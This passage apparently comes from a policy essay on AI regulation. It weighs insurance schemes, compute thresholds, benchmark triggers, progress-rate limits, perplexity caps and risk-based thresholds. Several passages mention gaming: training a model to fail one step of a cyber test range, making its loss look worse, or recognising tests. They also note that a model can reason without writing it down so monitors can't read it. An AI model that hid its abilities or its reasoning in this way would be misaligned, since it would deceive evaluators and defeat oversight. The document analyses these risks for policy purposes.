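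Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, and might be too large for such an exercise. They reply that insurers already study many of the same consequences, such as a mass cyberattack, whatever the cause. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. That seems doubtful if the AI version copies the terrorism exercise, which estimates only the cost of an event, not its probability. A regulator could use the results to decide how much insurance to require, but not to check whether a risk stays below a probability limit.

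The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Washington Examiner's *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program*. Congress then created the terrorism programme as a backstop for losses too large for insurers. It is due to expire at the end of 2027. Insurers pay the first part of any loss, and the government pays most of the rest above a threshold. In some cases the Treasury must recover its money through surcharges on other businesses' later premiums. A similar scheme for AI would spread the cost of a disaster across people who had no part in causing it.

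No version of this puts a price on the worst outcomes. Investors in a $500 million bond lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so the price depends almost entirely on the chance of a payout, not on how far the damage exceeds it. An insurer also has no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. A model whose main danger was extinction could therefore be cheap to insure.

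## Could AI rules use a standardised measure instead?

An AI rule could work like the bank formula. Every developer would calculate the same measure in the same way, an outsider could check it, and a model above a set level would need stronger safeguards. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, scores on standard tests of ability, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Standard test scores are the most useful of these today. But none of the three gives the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could manipulate all of them to some degree.

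The bank formula discourages manipulation because a bank can reduce its business indicator mainly by earning less, which few banks would do just to save capital. Under a good AI measure, a developer would likewise lose something by making a model look weaker than it is.

### Training compute

Some laws already use training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model. New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer can work out the figure from the chips it used and how long they ran, and it means the same thing at every company. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that an international authority could track computing power and energy use to find projects that needed inspection.

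Training compute no longer tracks ability well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many of these models took far less, and some had advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss them.

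On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest could still be above the threshold. That is a fair correction, but it may not hold for long. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10^26 operations in any training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the disclosure. Computing power would still matter a great deal, but much of it would be used for experiments and generating training data.

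Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower compute threshold of 10^25. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented figure). Lowering the threshold tenfold would then offset about two years of these gains, after which legislators would have to lower it again.

### Common tests of ability

Tests are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, is a typical example. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A rule triggered at 90% would have treated GPT-4.1 and every later model alike.

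One remedy is to combine many tests into an index and add harder ones as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic calculates its own version. An index stays useful longer than a single test, but it measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help someone attack a power grid.

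For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a narrower trigger that every company would share. A model meets it if it can reliably complete all 32 steps of an attack on a fixed test range, which is a simulated company network. Each model starts from the same point of entry, which makes the results comparable. A company could set a stricter limit, but not a looser one.

This would improve on private tests and wording that differs between companies. It would also give Anthropic, which has no cyber threshold, the same minimum as its rivals. The weak point is the word "reliably". A regulator would have to specify the number of trials as well as the pass mark, because a small number of trials leaves a model's true success rate very uncertain. If a model completes the range twice in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 56%. With 20 completions in 100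 trials, the interval narrows to about 13% to 29%.

It would also have to specify how much computing power a model can use on each attempt, because models do better on the range with more. Otherwise, a developer could keep a model below the trigger by testing it with little computing power, while a well-funded attacker used ten times as much.

The trigger doesn't depend on the estimate that AI adds $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, and would be the same if that estimate were ten times too high. This is an advantage, because many of the estimate's inputs are weak. But it also means that nobody can say how much risk the trigger represents. Mythos Preview had already completed the range in six of ten attempts, so the trigger can show that the strongest models need safeguards but can't be used to distinguish between them.

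### A limit on the rate of progress

People fear that automated AI research will speed up progress faster than they can respond. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that governments or developers might limit how much AI ability grows each year. Anterola and colleagues propose a test that could support such a rule. The test measures AI progress, establishes the normal trend, and checks whether a new model breaks it. They found that it covers the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use.

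Anthropic's published scores show how the test might work. Between June 2024 and February 2025, its models rose from 130 to 140.5 on its capability index, a gain of 10.5 points in eight months. Its unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, the same gain in three months, or about 2.7 times as fast. That would exceed a limit of twice the normal rate if the earlier period was normal and a point on the index represents the same improvement at both levels.

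Neither assumption is safe. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test scores may only rank models, showing that one is better than another but not by how much. Measuring a rate of progress requires knowing the size of each improvement. The choice of scale can also make progress appear to accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Steady doubling is a straight line on that scale but a constantly accelerating curve on the original one.

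Different measures can also give different results for the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration, nearly a doubling, on the Epoch index in April 2024, but only a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. Both accelerations roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason step by step, so a break in the trend can have a cause other than AI doing the research.

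A single model is weak evidence in any case. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and asks whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. A regulator could wait for more models to find out, but the test is meant to avoid delay. The regulator would also need to fix the baseline in advance, because if each new model is used to recalculate normal progress, a gradual acceleration will never break the trend.

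### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the newest candidate, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026). Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, called a token. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results on tasks such as writing code. Perplexity measures only pretraining.

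Suppose a test text has n tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next. Then

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of 2.7, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects the next set of abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

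Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in monitoring what their models do. Pachocki argues that loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't become less useful over time, as tests do. He adds that it may also warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and that developers can measure it before the reinforcement learning stage begins.

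Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses a different private collection. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore don't show that Anthropic's model is three times better at anything. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. An independent body could solve much of this by testing every model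 on the same secret text and measuring loss per character instead of per token. It would have to keep that text out of every company's training data.

Replying for Anthropic on December 4, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses everything models learn from reinforcement learning. The scores below are on Anthropic's capability index.

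| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The relationship between loss and ability has also changed since then. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

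Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or train partly towards a different goal, and get a worse loss without a worse finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing. Making a finished model look weak on an index of ability is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about its results. The same property makes the bank formula hard to game, but it offers less protection when a company keeps its best model for internal use, because the company has no customers to lose.

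The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. In Anthropic's automated tests, its four latest models behaved better as their pretraining got stronger, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. However, four models are a small sample, and the largest was also the best at recognising tests. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining carries a risk too, because it lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

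The first objection is decisive against a rule that uses loss alone, but Pachocki proposed common limits that would depend on loss "and other measurements". Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. Perplexity seems to be a good early warning but would be a poor choice as the only limit. The two companies may disagree less than their essays suggest.

The larger gap is the missing link between a model's loss and the harm it could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If so, a developer can't know in advance whether a model with a loss of 0.70 is safe and one with a loss of 0.68 is not.

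### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which would connect a simple trigger to actual harm. The company would still base its decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. Risk thresholds could play a larger direct role if risk estimates improved.

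Suppose a company accepts a rise of half a percentage point in the annual chance of a catastrophic attack. Using a risk model, it estimates that an AI system scoring 60% on some test would cause a rise of that size, so it sets the trigger at 60%. From then on, its staff only need to run the test.

The weakness is that the company may never check whether a given test score still corresponds to the same level of risk. Over the next two years, attackers may acquire better tools, defenders may improve, and the test questions may leak into training data. The risk at a score of 60% would then change, but the trigger would stay at 60%. Nobody is likely to notice, because catastrophes are too rare to reveal the error and the people running the test have no reason to redo the calculation.

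Still, this seems better than choosing the trigger without a risk estimate, if the company publishes the calculation and has to repeat it on a fixed date. Parts of the calculation can be checked sooner. Crime surveys could test Anterola and colleagues' assumption that public access to Mythos Preview adds 10% to ransomware attempts, though an increase that small would be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation. There would be almost no biological attacks to count.

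### Lessons from the 2014 bank proposals

Banks faced a similar choice between a fragile model and a crude formula. Ames and colleagues suggested several compromises in 2014, some of which would suit AI better than others.

Their first suggestion was that regulators fix the shape of the loss distribution and each bank estimate the scale from its own data. This would have removed most of the instability for the example bank. If the regulator sets the tail parameter at 0.7, the bank has to estimate only how often losses occur. With 100 losses in ten years, the likely range is about eight to twelve a year, which gives capital of €540 million to €717 million. When the bank also had to estimate the tail parameter, the range was €174 million to €2.3 billion.

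An AI regulator could likewise set standard values for the number of attackers and the damage a successful attack does, and leave developers to measure how much their models raise the chance of success. Two developers with the same test results would get the same risk estimate. Ames and colleagues thought bank regulators were well placed to set such values because they see data from every bank, and an AI regulator that received every company's incident reports would have a similar advantage. But any error in the regulator's values would affect every developer's estimate. If the regulator assumed a tenth of the true number of attackers, every developer would underestimate the risk tenfold. The estimates would still be useful for comparing models and safeguards.

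AI rules could also adapt the proposal to measure losses at the 95th percentile and apply a regulator's multiplier. A regulator could count thefts above $10 million involving an AI model and use them to estimate the rate of billion-dollar incidents. If the sizes of the thefts follow a Pareto distribution, that estimate depends on the distribution's tail parameter.

| Tail parameter | $10 million thefts for each $1 billion incident | Average time between $1 billion incidents |
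|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 200 years |
| 0.7 | About 720 | 14 years |
| 1.0 | 100 | 2 years |

The multiplier therefore hides the uncertainty about the tail without reducing it. Its advantage is that the regulator chooses it once, in public, and developers can't adjust it to suit themselves. The method could work for fraud and ordinary cybercrime, where small incidents are common and resemble large ones. It is of little use for biological attacks, or for a system that escapes human control, because smaller versions of these events may have different causes or may not exist.

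Averaging several models can also steady an estimate when their errors are independent, but AI risk models often share experts, crime statistics and scenarios. If they all leave out the same route to disaster, the average will leave it out too. A regulator would learn more from seeing the separate results and why they differ.

Ames and colleagues also wanted American banks' capital requirements to depend less closely on the output of the banks' models. AI developers have the opposite problem, since no particular rise in Anthropic's risk estimate requires a different decision. AI rules would do better to give the estimate a limited but definite role. An estimate above a set level could oblige a company to run more tests or tell the regulator, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. A low estimate would not excuse the company from safeguards that a common test had triggered, so the company would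 gain less from producing one.

### The cost of a common formula

A standard measure can miss a danger that its designers did not foresee. Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time, reinforcement learning produced models that could reason through long problems. A limit written in 2023 around pretraining loss would have missed almost all of this progress. When companies use different private tests, one of them may happen to catch a danger that the others miss, but if they all rely on the same measure, they all miss the same dangers.

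A binding measure also gives developers a reason to improve their score without reducing the risk. If the rule applies only when a model completes an entire test range, a company could train its model to fail one step and leave its other hacking skills intact. The bank formula had less of this problem because it was based on income, which banks don't want to reduce.

Using several measures makes this harder. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', and companies would wait some days before using a new internal model to help with research on more capable AI. But more measures also produce more false alarms. If any one of four independent measures can halt a release, and each has a 5% chance of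 doing so wrongly, about 19% of safe releases would be held up. A regulator could require further tests after one alarm and a halt after two, but some dangers may trigger only one alarm.
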